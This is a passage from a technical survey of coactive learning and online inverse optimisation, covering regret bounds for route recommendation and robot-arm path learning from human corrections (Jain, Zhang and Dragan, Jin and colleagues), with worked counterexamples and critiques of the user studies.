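The region's centre of gravity is the natural counterpart of the midpoint. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any cut through it removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. With one weight, volume and width are the same, so the possible regret shrinks at the same rate. With more weights, the region can become long and thin, with very little volume but still wide in one direction. A later cut across its length can then cause large regret. Guarantees for traditional cutting-plane methods cover only the number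 of steps until one cut passes close to the hidden point, not the regret from later cuts.

Gollapudi and colleagues solve this by thickening the region by 1/T on every side and using the centre of gravity of the thickened region. From here on, features and weights have length at most 1, so each trip adds at most 2 to the regret. If the region is wider than 50d/T in the direction of a cut, the cut shrinks the thickened volume by at least a tenth. That volume starts at no more than 2^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1 and never falls below that of a ball of radius 1/T. At most about 9.5 d ln(2T) such cuts are therefore possible, or roughly 690 for five features and a million trips. All other trips together add regret of order d, so the total is O(d log T).

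Without the thickening, the bound on total regret doesn't depend on T, but it grows with the number of features, d, as exp(O(d log d)). One factor in a proof of this bound is d^(2(d+1)), which is 64 for two features and about 244 million for five. Gollapudi and colleagues leave open whether the method's regret can actually be that large.

They also let the service offer a list of routes and count only the loss of the best one. This lowers the regret to O(d² log d) for any number of trips, if the driver still reveals the best route overall. However, the proof uses a list of about 200d⁴ routes, or 16,200 for three features.

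### A driver who finds only a better road

A driver may know a better route than the suggested one without knowing the best one. In a weaker variant of the problem, Gollapudi and colleagues assume only that the driver looks at a list of L routes and takes some route at least as good as the best one listed. The list needs at least two routes, because a driver shown only one could accept it every time, and the service would learn nothing.

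The service lists its own best guess and fills the other L − 1 places with random routes. If each trip has A possible routes, the best route gets one of the random places with probability (L − 1)/A, and the driver's choice must then be as good as the best route. Relying on this chance multiplies the regret by A/(L − 1), so the rates become O(A/(L − 1) · d log T) and A/(L − 1) · exp(O(d log d)). With 100 routes and a list of five, the factor is 25.

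Gollapudi and colleagues prove that large regret is unavoidable when there are very many routes. In their construction, one familiar road is worth 0.2 to the driver, one excellent road 0.8, and every other road at most 0.08. Whenever the list omits the excellent road, the driver takes the familiar one, so the service loses at least 0.6 and learns only that the excellent road wasn't on the list. The number of roads it has to try grows exponentially with d, and so does the regret, even if the lists are exponentially long too. If the service suggests the familiar road, the driver's response recovers none of the available gain, so the response isn't α-informative for any positive α.

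### From √T to a constant

Inverse optimisation is the study of how to recover a person's objective from their decisions. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Burton and Toint's 1992 work on shortest paths. Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider turned it into an online problem in 2017, and *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) gives the full version. Their learner makes a decision with its current weights, sees an expert's decision and updates the weights. Online gradient descent on the surrogate loss that the preference perceptron also uses gives an average regret of order 1/√T.

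This analysis makes little use of the fact that the expert's decision is the best one under w*. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used it to reach regret of order d⁴ ln T, and Gollapudi and colleagues improved this to d ln T. Both methods must store a region whose description gets longer with every trip. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the thickened-region method takes at least d⁵T³ steps per trip. In 2025 they achieved the same regret with the online Newton step, a second-order version of gradient descent whose work per trip does not grow with T. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) then removed a computationally demanding projection from each update.

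Several 2026 papers removed the logarithm, some with extra assumptions. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, proved a bound of O(d log d) for menus with a special discrete structure. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) assumes a uniform margin and bounds both the regret and the number of mistakes by constants.

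*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gave the first constant regret bound for arbitrary menus that grows only polynomially with d. The algorithm keeps a huge number of candidate weights at many levels of precision. Each candidate votes for the routes it rates as nearly best, and the service suggests the route with the most votes. The algorithm removes candidates that did not vote for the driver's route, and doubles the votes of those that voted for the driver's route but not the suggested one. The regret is O(d), and for every ε at once, the number of trips with a loss above ε is O(d log(1/ε)). But the number of candidates grows like T to a power proportional to d, so the algorithm is impractical for more than a few features.

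Cai and colleagues reached O(d) regret with about d² operations per trip, plus the work of finding one best route. Their learner keeps an estimate of the weights and a matrix that records how much it has learned in each direction. After a refusal, it takes longer steps in directions it has learned less about, and the regret depends on the sum of the squared step lengths. They explain the improvement using the case of a single weight. Under the older type of update, the squares shrink like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t grows like ln T, reaching 14.4 after a million trips. The new update records each refusal more strongly once the steps are short, so the squares shrink like 1/t², and the sum of 1/t² never exceeds 1.65.

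*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the rate to O(√d) with a randomised algorithm, but without a practical limit on its running time. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) then achieved the same rate with a deterministic algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It modifies the method of Cai and colleagues so that the learner erases an old record when its estimate moves far from where it made that record, which allows the learner to make stronger records.

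| Result | Order of total regret | Five features, a million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | 1,000 |
| Gollapudi and colleagues; Sakaue and colleagues | d ln T | 69 |
| Dewasurendra; Cai and colleagues | d | 5 |
| Sakaue; Gupta and colleagues | √d | 2.2 |

The last column leaves out constants, which can matter more than the rate. The bound of Gupta and colleagues is about 13√d, or 29 for five features. The randomised algorithm's bound is 2²¹√d, or 4.7 million, which is more than a service could lose in a million trips even if it made the worst suggestion every time. (Sakaue did not try to optimise this constant.)

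No algorithm can do better than order √d. Sakaue and colleagues built an example for this bound in 2025 that resembles the one for search rankings, with a new feature on each of the first d trips. The signs of the weights are random, so the service guesses wrong half the time. Each wrong guess loses 2/√d, so the expected regret after d trips is √d. Cai and colleagues note that the same limit holds in the cutting-plane problem even if the learner also sees the exact size of each loss, because it sees this only after guessing.

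In some cities, all routes differ along only k independent combinations of features, where k is less than d. A version of the algorithm by Cai and colleagues then has regret of order k instead of d, and it doesn't need k as an input.

These results are very new. Cai and colleagues got their main result from Cogentic, an AI system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no human input beyond the first prompt. They then verified the proof. Sakaue checked the central claim of the randomised result with Lean, a proof-checking program, assuming some standard theorems.

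### When the driver does not take the best route

One misleading choice can make the interval method fail. Suppose that on trip 2 the toll road had saved 10 minutes for $3.50, and the driver had taken it by mistake. The service would have narrowed the range for v to between $0.35 and $0.40, permanently excluding the true value of $0.30. Once she refused a toll road at $0.32 a minute, no value of v would have fitted all her choices.

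The newer methods of Cai, Gupta and their colleagues don't rule out any weights, so later choices can correct the estimate. They only need the driver's route to be at least as good as the suggested one, but regret is then measured against the route she took. If her choices are also α-informative without slack, dividing the bound on that regret by α gives a bound on the regret against the best route. For the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, that is about 13√d/α. The preference perceptron's bound on the same scale is 2√T/α, so with ten features the new bound is lower after about 420 trips.

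Drivers will sometimes choose a route that is worse than the suggested one. Let C be the total utility that the driver loses on such trips compared with following the suggestions. Cai and colleagues prove a bound of O(d + C) on the regret from the remaining trips, and a linear dependence on C is unavoidable. Their algorithm needs an upper limit on C in advance because its steps shrink so fast that the estimate can only move a limited distance in total. Enough bad choices early on could push the estimate too far away for any number of later good choices to bring it back. Oki and Sakaue's algorithm needs no such limit for the special menus they study. It detects corrupted choices as they occur, and its regret is O((C + 1) d log d), where C is their own measure of corruption.

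Other bounds use D_T, the driver's total shortfall against the best route. When α = 1, D_T is the sum of the slack terms ξ_t.

| Result | Compared with | Order of total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues | The driver's routes | d ln T + √(D_T d ln T) |
| Dewasurendra | The best routes | d + D_T |

*Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) gives the newest bound on regret against the driver's routes, O(√d + d^(1/4)√D_T), and the learner doesn't need D_T as an input. With d = 16 features and a driver who loses 0.01 per trip compared with the best routes, D_T is 100 after 10,000 trips, and the bound, without its constant, is 4 + 2 × 10 = 24. Because the bound grows with √D_T, the average shortfall per trip against the driver's own choices tends to zero. Against the best routes, the bound also includes the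 driver's loss of 100, which brings it to 124, and its average per trip never falls below the driver's 0.01. The service is therefore guaranteed to become about as good as the driver, though not necessarily better.

### What a choice of route can mean

Gollapudi and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence on whether real drivers choose as the model assumes. Bärmann and colleagues tested their algorithms in computational experiments on several optimisation problems. Dewasurendra used real people's judgements of films, treating the MovieLens ratings of ten users as imperfect choices. His algorithm had a lower average loss than either the ratings themselves or an earlier type of online learner, but he calculated the loss from a statistical model of the users' tastes and did not ask the users about the suggestions.

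A driver can leave the suggested route for many reasons unrelated to how she weighs time against tolls. She may have missed a turn, or stuck to a familiar road out of habit when the suggestion was better. She may know about roadworks that the service has no feature for, or need to stop for petrol. Her preferences may also vary, so that no single v describes her, for example if she is in a hurry on weekdays but not on Sundays.

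The basic model also treats every accepted suggestion as the best route. But suppose the driver in the toll example trusts the service and never checks the alternatives. On trip 1 she would pay $8 to save time worth $6 to her, and do so again on every similar trip. She would lose $2 each time, but the service would never receive a correction, so its regret compared with her own choices would be zero.

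## Household and checkout robots taught by ranking and repositioning

A navigation service chooses from a limited number of roads, but a robot arm can carry a glass across a kitchen along infinitely many paths. People prefer paths that keep a full glass upright, keep a knife well away from anyone nearby, and move a heavy box around the eggs instead of over them.

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) introduced the trajectory preference perceptron, which adapts the preference perceptron to this problem. A longer article, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), includes a proof and experiments on two two-armed robots. PR2 did household chores, and Baxter moved groceries at a checkout.

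### What the robot measures

The robot scores a path as w·φ(x,y), where y is now a whole movement of the arm and x describes the objects around the arm. Some features concern the object in the robot's hand and the objects it passes. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. For each ordered pair of labels, the robot learns four weights: three for the distance between the two objects (one per direction) and one for whether the second object is directly below the first. It can therefore learn from one laptop that liquids should not pass over electronics, and apply this to a radio. Six labels give 36 ordered pairs and 144 weights.

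Another 75 features describe the path itself. Twenty-seven record the positions of the robot's elbow and wrist, which helps it avoid contorted postures. Another 28 record how much the object tilts and shakes, and the remaining 20 record the object's distance from nearby surfaces and from the goal. The robot computes most of these features separately for the beginning, middle and end of the path, because putting a cup down may need more care than lifting it.

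All this took a lot of manual design, as one NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* complained. The robot also received complete information about the objects and their labels, so the experiments exclude perception errors.

### Three ways to correct a path

The preference perceptron has to present the option with the highest score, which is impractical when the options are continuous. Jain and colleagues instead sample a limited set of collision-free paths with rapidly-exploring random trees, a planning method that grows branches of random movements until one reaches the goal. This method can return many similar paths, so the researchers add imaginary obstacles that block the paths already found. The robot then sorts the sampled paths by score and proposes the top one. People watch the proposal in a simulator before the arm moves,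 because early proposals can be far from what they want. They can correct it in three ways.

- **Re-ranking:** the person watches the sampled paths in order of score and clicks on the first one that is better than the top one.
- **Moving the arm by hand:** Baxter's arm becomes effectively weightless when somebody holds its wrist, so the person can push it into a better position at any point of the path.
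- **Dragging a waypoint:** PR2 lacks this mode, so the person drags a marker in a simulator instead.

The two manual methods are useful when every path on the list is bad, or when the top path is good except for a small error. Whichever method the person uses, the robot then makes the usual preference perceptron update. How far a change at one point should spread along the path is a question for later work.

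### When the person finds a path that the robot missed

The regret bound is the one Shivaswamy and Joachims proved for the preference perceptron, with the same 1/√T rate and slack term. Jain and colleagues stated it without a proof in their 2013 paper and supplied one in their 2016 article. In their reply to the NeurIPS referees, they wrote that they had extended coactive learning to continuous paths while keeping its theoretical guarantees.

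One step of that proof doesn't always hold. To bound the squared length of the weights, the proof drops the term 2w_t·Δ_t, assuming that the corrected path cannot score higher than the robot's own path under the current weights. This is true for re-ranking, since the person picks from a list that the robot has already sorted. But a path that somebody makes by hand may not be on the list, and the robot may score it above everything it sampled. In that case the algorithm changes the weights even though they already favor the person's path and the robot simply failed to find it.

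Suppose the corrected path never outscores the robot's by more than some fixed δ. The squared length then grows by at most 4R² + 2δ per round, and the rest of the proof gives

Reg_T / T ≤ ‖w*‖√(4R² + 2δ) / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ_t ξ_t

The rate is unchanged, and the first term is larger by a factor of √(1 + δ/(2R²)). With R = 1, a δ of 1 makes it 22% larger and a δ of 6 doubles it.

However, a fixed δ is hard to guarantee, because differences in score grow with the weights. Suppose the planner samples so thoroughly that every possible path has a sampled path within distance ρ of it in feature space. The corrected path can still outscore the robot's by as much as ρ‖w_t‖. The squared length then satisfies

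‖w_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖w_t‖² + 2ρ‖w_t‖ + 4R²

and by induction the length after T rounds is at most ρT + 2R√T. The bound becomes

Reg_T / T ≤ ρ‖w*‖/α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ_t ξ_t

The new first term doesn't shrink with T and has the same effect as a slack of ρ‖w*‖ in every round. With R = 1, ρ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, it is 10% of the largest possible regret. A planner could avoid it by sampling more finely as the weights grow, but the algorithm has no rule for this.

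The robot can get stuck. Suppose it carries a glass of water past a laptop every day, and the person cares equally about steadiness and clearance from the laptop, so w* = (1, 1). The planner finds the same two paths each time.

| Path | Clearance | Steadiness | Utility | Robot's score after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (sampled) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Slow (sampled) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
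| Made by hand (not sampled) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.42 |

On the first day all the scores are zero and the robot happens to take the direct path. The person moves the arm along the third path, which is optimal, so α = 1 and there is no slack. The weights become (0.5, −0.1), which still score the direct path above the slow one. The robot proposes the direct path again, and the same correction changes the weights by the same amount. After n corrections the weights are (0.5n, −0.1n), the order of the paths is the same, and the regret is still 0.4 a day. If the planner had found the third path, the robot would have taken it from the second day on and had no further regret.

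Random sampling varies from day to day, so a real planner would probably find a path similar to the third one eventually. Re-ranking avoids the problem, but if the list contains no good path, no click can close much of the gap to the best possible path, and the shortfall appears in the regret bound as slack.

### A way to repair the proof

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) explicitly assumes the condition that the proof needs and gives a way to enforce it. The method assumes that the person improves a solution in small steps and that the learner sees every step. The learner then takes as its correction the last intermediate solution that it does not score higher than its own. At least one such solution exists if the learner's own solution is locally optimal, meaning that no single step of the kind the person uses would raise its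 score.

For a robot arm, this would mean improving the top path with the small movements a person might make by hand, until none of them raises the score. Random trees don't do this, but Jain and colleagues mention that a robot could pass its learned scores to a separate program that optimises paths.

Goetschalckx and colleagues bound the person's effort instead of the regret. If every step raises the utility by at least κ, the preference perceptron needs an average of at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T) steps per round over T rounds. For a variant that multiplies each update by the number of steps, the total number of steps is at most 4R²‖w*‖²/κ², regardless of the number of rounds. Counting only the rounds in which the weights change in the proof gives the same limit for the plain perceptron. So if the assumptions hold, a person who ignores small flaws will eventually have nothing left to correct.

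One of their simulations deliberately breaks the assumption of local optimality. The solver searches two moves ahead to find a path along the edges of a seven-dimensional cube, while the simulated expert improves the path by reordering three moves at a time. Because the expert searches differently, even a solver with the true weights would sometimes need correcting. The variant with larger updates did best on this task. It did worst at planning tours for four salespeople when there was no noise, possibly because the large early corrections had too much influence.

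### Results on rated paths

To compare algorithms, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 2,100 paths from 35 household tasks and 1,300 paths from 16 checkout tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The algorithms had no access to these ratings, which the researchers used only to judge how well each algorithm ranked the paths.

The measure was nDCG, a normalised form of the discounted cumulative gain used for search rankings. nDCG@k divides the gain of the first k paths, calculated from ratings instead of relevance, by the highest gain any order could reach. If a robot ranks three paths with ratings of 4, 5 and 2, in that order, its nDCG@1, which considers only the top path, is 4/5 = 0.8. Its nDCG@3 is about 0.96, because the best path is only one place too low. The table shows nDCG@1 averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, for robots that started without any training.

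| Method | Baxter, checkout | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats corrections as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The learner in the third row is an online version of maximum margin planning, a method designed for expert demonstrations. After each correction, it retrains on all the corrections so far and treats each one as the best possible path. Since people only improve on the path they are shown, these examples increasingly contradict one another. The method did badly even though the researchers chose one of its settings in hindsight to favour it. In household tasks where only the object in the robot's hand mattered, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.93 for the perceptron. With a person nearby, it scored 0.36, compared with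 0.78.

An nDCG@1 of 0.89 means that the robot's top path had, on average, 89% of the rating of the best path on the list. This is similar to measuring regret, but it leaves out any better paths the planner failed to put on the list. The ratings also reflect an expert's preferences, which may differ from those of the robot's users.

Most of the benefit came from a few features. In the 2013 checkout experiments, Jain and colleagues found that the features for tilting and shaking reached 0.86 on their own, while the features for pairs of objects reached 0.76.

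The robot's learning also carried over to new tasks. A robot trained on similar tasks started with better rankings than an untrained one, although the untrained one caught up after enough corrections. Transfer was weakest when both the object and the surroundings were new. A support vector machine trained on the experts' ratings was even better at the start of a new checkout task, but the perceptron overtook it after about five corrections.

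Jain and colleagues also compared three kinds of re-ranking on the checkout data. The user either clicked on the first path that was better than the top one, watched the top five and chose the best, or chose the best of five random paths. The random version imitates a robot that cannot search for its highest-scoring path. It improved slowly, needing more rounds than the other two to reach a given nDCG@1. The researchers attribute the slow improvement to a lower α, though they did not estimate α for any of the three. In all three, the user chose from paths that the planner had sampled, so the comparison does not test corrections made by hand.

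### Seven people train the robots

Jain and colleagues first submitted their paper with a user study of two participants, which a NeurIPS referee considered too few to mean much. They then added a study with five people on the Baxter robot. The two participants on PR2 already knew its simulator. Each person received ten tasks, one at a time, and corrected the robot until satisfied with its top-ranked path.

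On Baxter, people needed about three re-rankings and two manual corrections per task, so about two in five corrections were manual, the kind for which the proof may not hold. Training took 5.5 minutes on average, ranging from 4.6 to 7.8 minutes per person. The two people on PR2 needed similar numbers of corrections. People made more manual corrections on the harder tasks, where they wanted to fix a particular point precisely.

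The regret bound cannot explain such fast learning. After five rounds, it only limits the average regret to 45% of its maximum even if every correction is perfect, and it gives no information if α is below 0.45. The study did not measure regret, since nobody knew the best possible path for each person. It did not measure α either. When a referee asked what happens if a correction makes the path worse, Jain and colleagues answered that corrections only have to be informative on average, but they did not check whether the participants' corrections met this condition.

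A person can also be satisfied with a path that isn't the best one. The five people who taught Baxter rated their own paths 3.8 out of 5 on average. Two of them rated other people's paths higher, by 0.2 and 0.7 points, although both differences are smaller than the variation between tasks. Training stopped once a person was satisfied, so the study couldn't show whether further corrections would spoil a good path, as stray clicks can spoil a search ranking that is already good.

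## A robot arm corrected at one point of its path

A person who moves a Baxter robot's arm by hand changes one point of a path that may have dozens, and the robot has to infer what they wanted for the rest. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) compared several ways of doing this, first in simulation and then with 26 people.

In each round, the robot plans the path with the lowest cost under its current weights. The person picks one point on the path and moves it. The robot infers a whole corrected path from that point, then updates its weights as the preference perceptron does. A learning rate scales each update, and the signs are reversed because the weights describe a cost.

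Zhang and Dragan also write that expected regret has an upper bound of order 1/√N after N rounds, as long as the person's corrections lead to paths with "lower cost in expectation". They cite the 2015 article by Shivaswamy and Joachims for this, but the theorem there requires each correction to recover at least a fraction α of the possible gain, with the same α in every round. Zhang and Dragan's looser condition would allow corrections that recover an arbitrarily small fraction of that gain.

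### Corrections that always help and never add up

This counterexample comes from neither paper. Let each outcome be an arrow of length 1 in a plane, such as the direction in which a gripper points. The features of an arrow are its two coordinates, and the person's weights are w* = (1, 0). An arrow's utility is therefore its first coordinate, and its cost is the negative of its utility. The best arrow is (1, 0), with utility 1.

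The robot's weights start at zero, so its first choice is arbitrary. Suppose it chooses (0, −1), which has utility 0, and the person turns the arrow to (sin 0.05, cos 0.05), which has utility 0.05. (Angles are in radians, and 0.05 is about 3 degrees.) The update makes the weights (sin 0.05, 1 + cos 0.05), so the robot's second choice is (sin 0.025, cos 0.025). Each later correction turns the robot's choice towards the best arrow, by 0.025 in round 2 and by half the previous angle in every round after that.

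| Round | Utility of the choice | Utility of the correction | Regret | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0500 | 1.0000 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 | 0.9750 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.0500 | 0.9625 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.0437 | 0.0500 | 0.9563 | 0.65% |
| 10 | 0.0499 | 0.0500 | 0.9501 | 0.01% |

The robot hardly moves because its weights have a length of about 2. A correction through a small angle δ adds a sideways change of length δ, which turns the weights by only about δ/2. The turns after the first update add up to half of 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 + …, which is 0.025. The robot's choice therefore never moves much more than 0.05 from (0, 1), and its regret stays above 0.94 in every round.

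Every correction in this example is certain to lower the cost, not just in expectation. The robot also finds the best arrow for its weights every time, so planning error isn't the cause. A constant learning rate wouldn't help either, because when the weights start at zero, it multiplies them all by the same number, which doesn't change the robot's choices.

The corrected arrow always points in almost exactly the direction of the first correction. A person who has settled for a mediocre position and keeps restoring it would correct the robot in much the same way, so this behavior need not be perverse.

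For any fixed α, the slack in this example approaches 0.95α, so the slack term in the bound approaches 0.95. The bound is still correct, but it does not guarantee that regret will fall.

### Why the looser wording is common

Other researchers, like Zhang and Dragan, have described a correction simply as an improvement. Jain and colleagues wrote that feedback only has to be incrementally better in expectation for their algorithm to converge, although they gave the exact condition, with α, later in the article. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) describes an α-informative user as one who can always improve on the system's choice when it is not the best. Even Shivaswamy and Joachims first define a correction as any option with higher utility, then add in a footnote that it has to be better by a margin.

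With a few fixed options, anyone who always improves the robot's choice is α-informative for some α above zero. On the mug desk, α is 0.75 because every improvement recovers at least 75% of the gap. The smallest share comes from moving the mug from the laptop to the back corner. A robot arm, however, can follow infinitely many paths, so an improvement can recover an arbitrarily small share of the gap.

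### What the corrections have to satisfy

The claim becomes true under expected α-informative feedback, with a fixed α above zero and total slack that grows no faster than √N. The improvement must then be proportional to the gap on average. It can become tiny only if the gap does too, as when a person makes ever finer adjustments to a nearly correct path. In the counterexample, the improvements shrink while the gap stays at about 0.95.

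The expectation also has to be over the person's responses to the robot's current choice. Suppose a person always moves the mug from the laptop to the back corner, but leaves it alone if it is already in the back corner. Testing both spots equally often would give an average improvement of 0.3 and an average gap of 0.5, which would suggest α = 0.6. But a robot that learns from this person chooses the back corner from the second morning on, where the person makes no improvement and the regret stays at 0.2 a day.

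Slack does no lasting harm if it averages out, but a persistent bias does, as *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* found when the feedback came from clicks. For example, a person who always sees the table from the same side may misjudge the distance between the cup and the laptop by the same few centimetres every time.

The condition gets harder to meet as the robot approaches the path that the person wants, because the range of helpful magnitudes shrinks (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020, *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*). Suppose the cost is the squared distance between the cup and its ideal position, and the person always pushes the cup 5 cm in exactly the right direction. If the cup is 10 cm away, the cost falls from 100 to 25. If it is 2 cm away, the push carries it 3 cm past the ideal position, and the cost rises from 4 to 9.

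Jin and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated a swinging pendulum with a perceptron-style learner and corrections that were always in the right direction. With the largest of three correction magnitudes, regret jumped after about 30 corrections, when the learner had almost converged. Regret did not jump with a magnitude 20% smaller, and learning was slow with one 36% smaller. The simulated person corrected the pendulum at different random moments in each test, so chance may explain part of the difference.

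### From one point to a whole path

The correction ȳ_t in the regret bound is a complete path, but the person supplied only one point of it and the robot supplied the rest. Whether a correction lowers the cost therefore depends on the robot's guess as well as the person's judgement.

Zhang and Dragan have the robot make the smallest change to its path that passes through the new point and keeps the start and the end in place. In symbols, it chooses the path ȳ that minimises

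½ ‖ȳ − y‖²_A, where ‖v‖²_A = vᵀAv

The matrix A sets the norm, the measure of how large a change is, and different norms spread the correction in different ways.

- **Euclidean norm:** A is the identity matrix, and the size of a change is the sum of the squared distances that the points move. Moving any other point would make the change larger, so only the corrected point moves. Jain and colleagues implicitly use this rule.
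- **Velocities norm:** the size of a change depends on how much the displacement differs between neighbouring points. The smallest change is then a straight ramp from the start of the path up to the corrected point, and another down to the end.
- **Gaussian kernel:** the inverse of A contains values from a bell curve, whose width σ sets how far along the path the correction spreads.

A small example shows how much this choice matters. A path has five points, all at height 0, and its two ends are fixed. The person wants the three interior points at height 1 but also dislikes sudden changes of height. The cost is the total shortfall of the interior points from height 1 plus the sum of the squared steps between neighbouring points. The initial cost is 3 + 0 = 3. The person then raises the middle point to height 1.

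| Inferred path | Heights | Shortfall | Squared steps | Cost | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Euclidean norm | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −80% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0, 0.14, 1, 0.14, 0 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 3.26 | −21% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0, 0.54, 1, 0.54, 0 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.92 | 86% |
| Velocities norm | 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
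| Best path | 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 100% |

The person makes the same gesture in every row, moving the middle point to its exact position on the best path. The cost still rises from 3 to 4 under the Euclidean norm, but it falls to 2 under the velocities norm.

The robot then learns from the path it inferred. Under the Euclidean norm, the shortfall falls by 1 and the squared steps rise by 2, so the update favours jerky paths more strongly than high ones. The robot added this jerk itself when it inferred the path, but the update treats it as the person's preference.

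Moving a single point also achieves less as the path gets finer. Suppose the person cares only about height and doesn't mind the steps. With three interior points, raising one recovers a third of the possible gain. With 99, it recovers about 1%, and the regret bound is not informative until after about 9,800 rounds. Under the velocities norm, the same gesture on the finer path recovers just over half of the gain, and the threshold drops to four rounds. Zhang and Dragan accept that the Euclidean rule might make sense for the paths that random trees produce, which have a few points far apart, but they doubt that it matches what people want from a smooth path with many points.

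Spreading a correction widely can also raise the cost. Suppose the person in the example minds steps only a quarter as much, and a lamp hangs over the second point, adding 4 to the cost for each unit of height there. The cost again starts at 3. Moving only the middle point lowers it to 2.5, but the velocities norm also lifts the second point towards the lamp, which raises the cost to 3.25.

### Simple and cluttered scenes in simulation

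Zhang and Dragan simulated a robot arm among boxes of several types to find out how often each of these things happens. The simulated person wanted the arm to stay near some types and away from others. They varied the number of types and the number of boxes of each type, and generated 25 random scenes for every combination, each with random hidden weights. They scaled the costs so that the best path cost 0 and the initial straight-line path cost 1.

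In each round, the simulated person found the point where the robot's path differed most from the best path and moved that point to the corresponding point on the best path. In scenes with few boxes and few types, norms that spread this change widely along the path led to lower costs. In cluttered scenes, norms that spread it narrowly did better, because a wide change also moves distant parts of the path past other boxes, and the robot treats the new distances to those boxes as something the person asked for. Overall, the velocities norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm, except in scenes with both many boxes and many types.

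These simulations are easier than real use for every norm, because the simulated person knows the best path and places the chosen point exactly on it. The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for each norm against the simulated person's hidden weights, which someone who buys a robot would not have. Wider spreading needed lower rates. With an exact planner and weights that start at zero, the rate would make no difference, so its effect presumably comes from the way their planning program works.

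### A study with 26 people and a JACO2 arm

Zhang and Dragan then recruited 26 students at Berkeley, 15 of whom had a technical background, to teach a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to carry a cup low over the table and keep it away from a laptop. Participants named a point on the path and then moved the arm by hand at that point, while the robot compensated for the arm's weight.

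Each participant taught the robot twice, once with the Euclidean norm and once with the velocities norm, in an order that varied between participants. They could give up to five corrections each time and stopped early if the path looked perfect. Zhang and Dragan gave each participant one of two environments and one of two instructions. Some participants could correct the path anywhere, while others had to correct it at the point furthest from the best path, as the simulated person had done.

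Costs fell as the corrections accumulated, and they were lower with the velocities norm (p < 0.0001). The researchers had meant one environment to favour spreading corrections widely and the other to favour keeping them local. The velocities norm had lower costs in both, although the difference was only marginally significant in one.

Under the velocities norm, participants rated the inferred paths as closer to what they had in mind and gave higher ratings to the paths the robot planned afterwards. They also agreed more strongly that the robot understood how they wanted the task done, that they could anticipate its response to a correction, and that they knew what to do to get the right result. Ratings of how easy the arm was to move did not detectably differ, which is reassuring because the arm felt the same in both conditions and a general liking for one method might have raised those ratings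 too.

People who chose where to correct achieved lower costs than those who had to look for the largest error. Zhang and Dragan were surprised by this, and suggest that people know intuitively where a correction will help. This is the least secure of their results, because it compares different people and has a p-value of 0.041. The participants who chose freely also rated the inferred paths lower than the others did, despite achieving lower costs.

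The study provides little evidence about the regret bound. As in the Baxter study, five corrections are too few for the bound to be informative unless α exceeds about 0.45, and Zhang and Dragan do not report α. They could have estimated it, because they set the weights themselves and so could calculate the costs of the planned, inferred and best paths in every round. However, they report costs only for the planned paths. For the inferred paths they give the participants' ratings, which measure how well a path matched the person's intention, not the share of the possible gain it recovered.

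Because the weights had to be known, the researchers showed participants the best path under those weights before the teaching began and asked them to recreate it. This made the cost measurable but the task less natural, as Zhang and Dragan acknowledge. People at home have no finished path to copy. Someone who has just seen the right answer can probably place a point more accurately than someone who vaguely wants the cup kept away from the laptop, so the corrections in this study may have been unusually good.

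### Learning only from the direction of a push

Jin and colleagues object to inferring an intended path at all. The step adds settings that somebody has to choose and can introduce features the person never wanted, like the jerk in the five-point path. Zhang and Dragan themselves suggest that later methods might skip this step.

The method of Jin and colleagues uses only the moment of a correction and its direction. It assumes that a small step in that direction would lower the hidden cost, however far the person pushed. Half of all directions meet this condition, whether the robot is far from the right path or close to it. The robot uses a model of its own movement to convert each correction into a linear inequality that the person's weights must satisfy. It discards all weights that violate the inequality, as the cutting-plane methods for route recommendation do. Its next guess is the centre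 of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. With d weights, each correction removes at least 1/d of the region's volume, or at least 20% with five weights.

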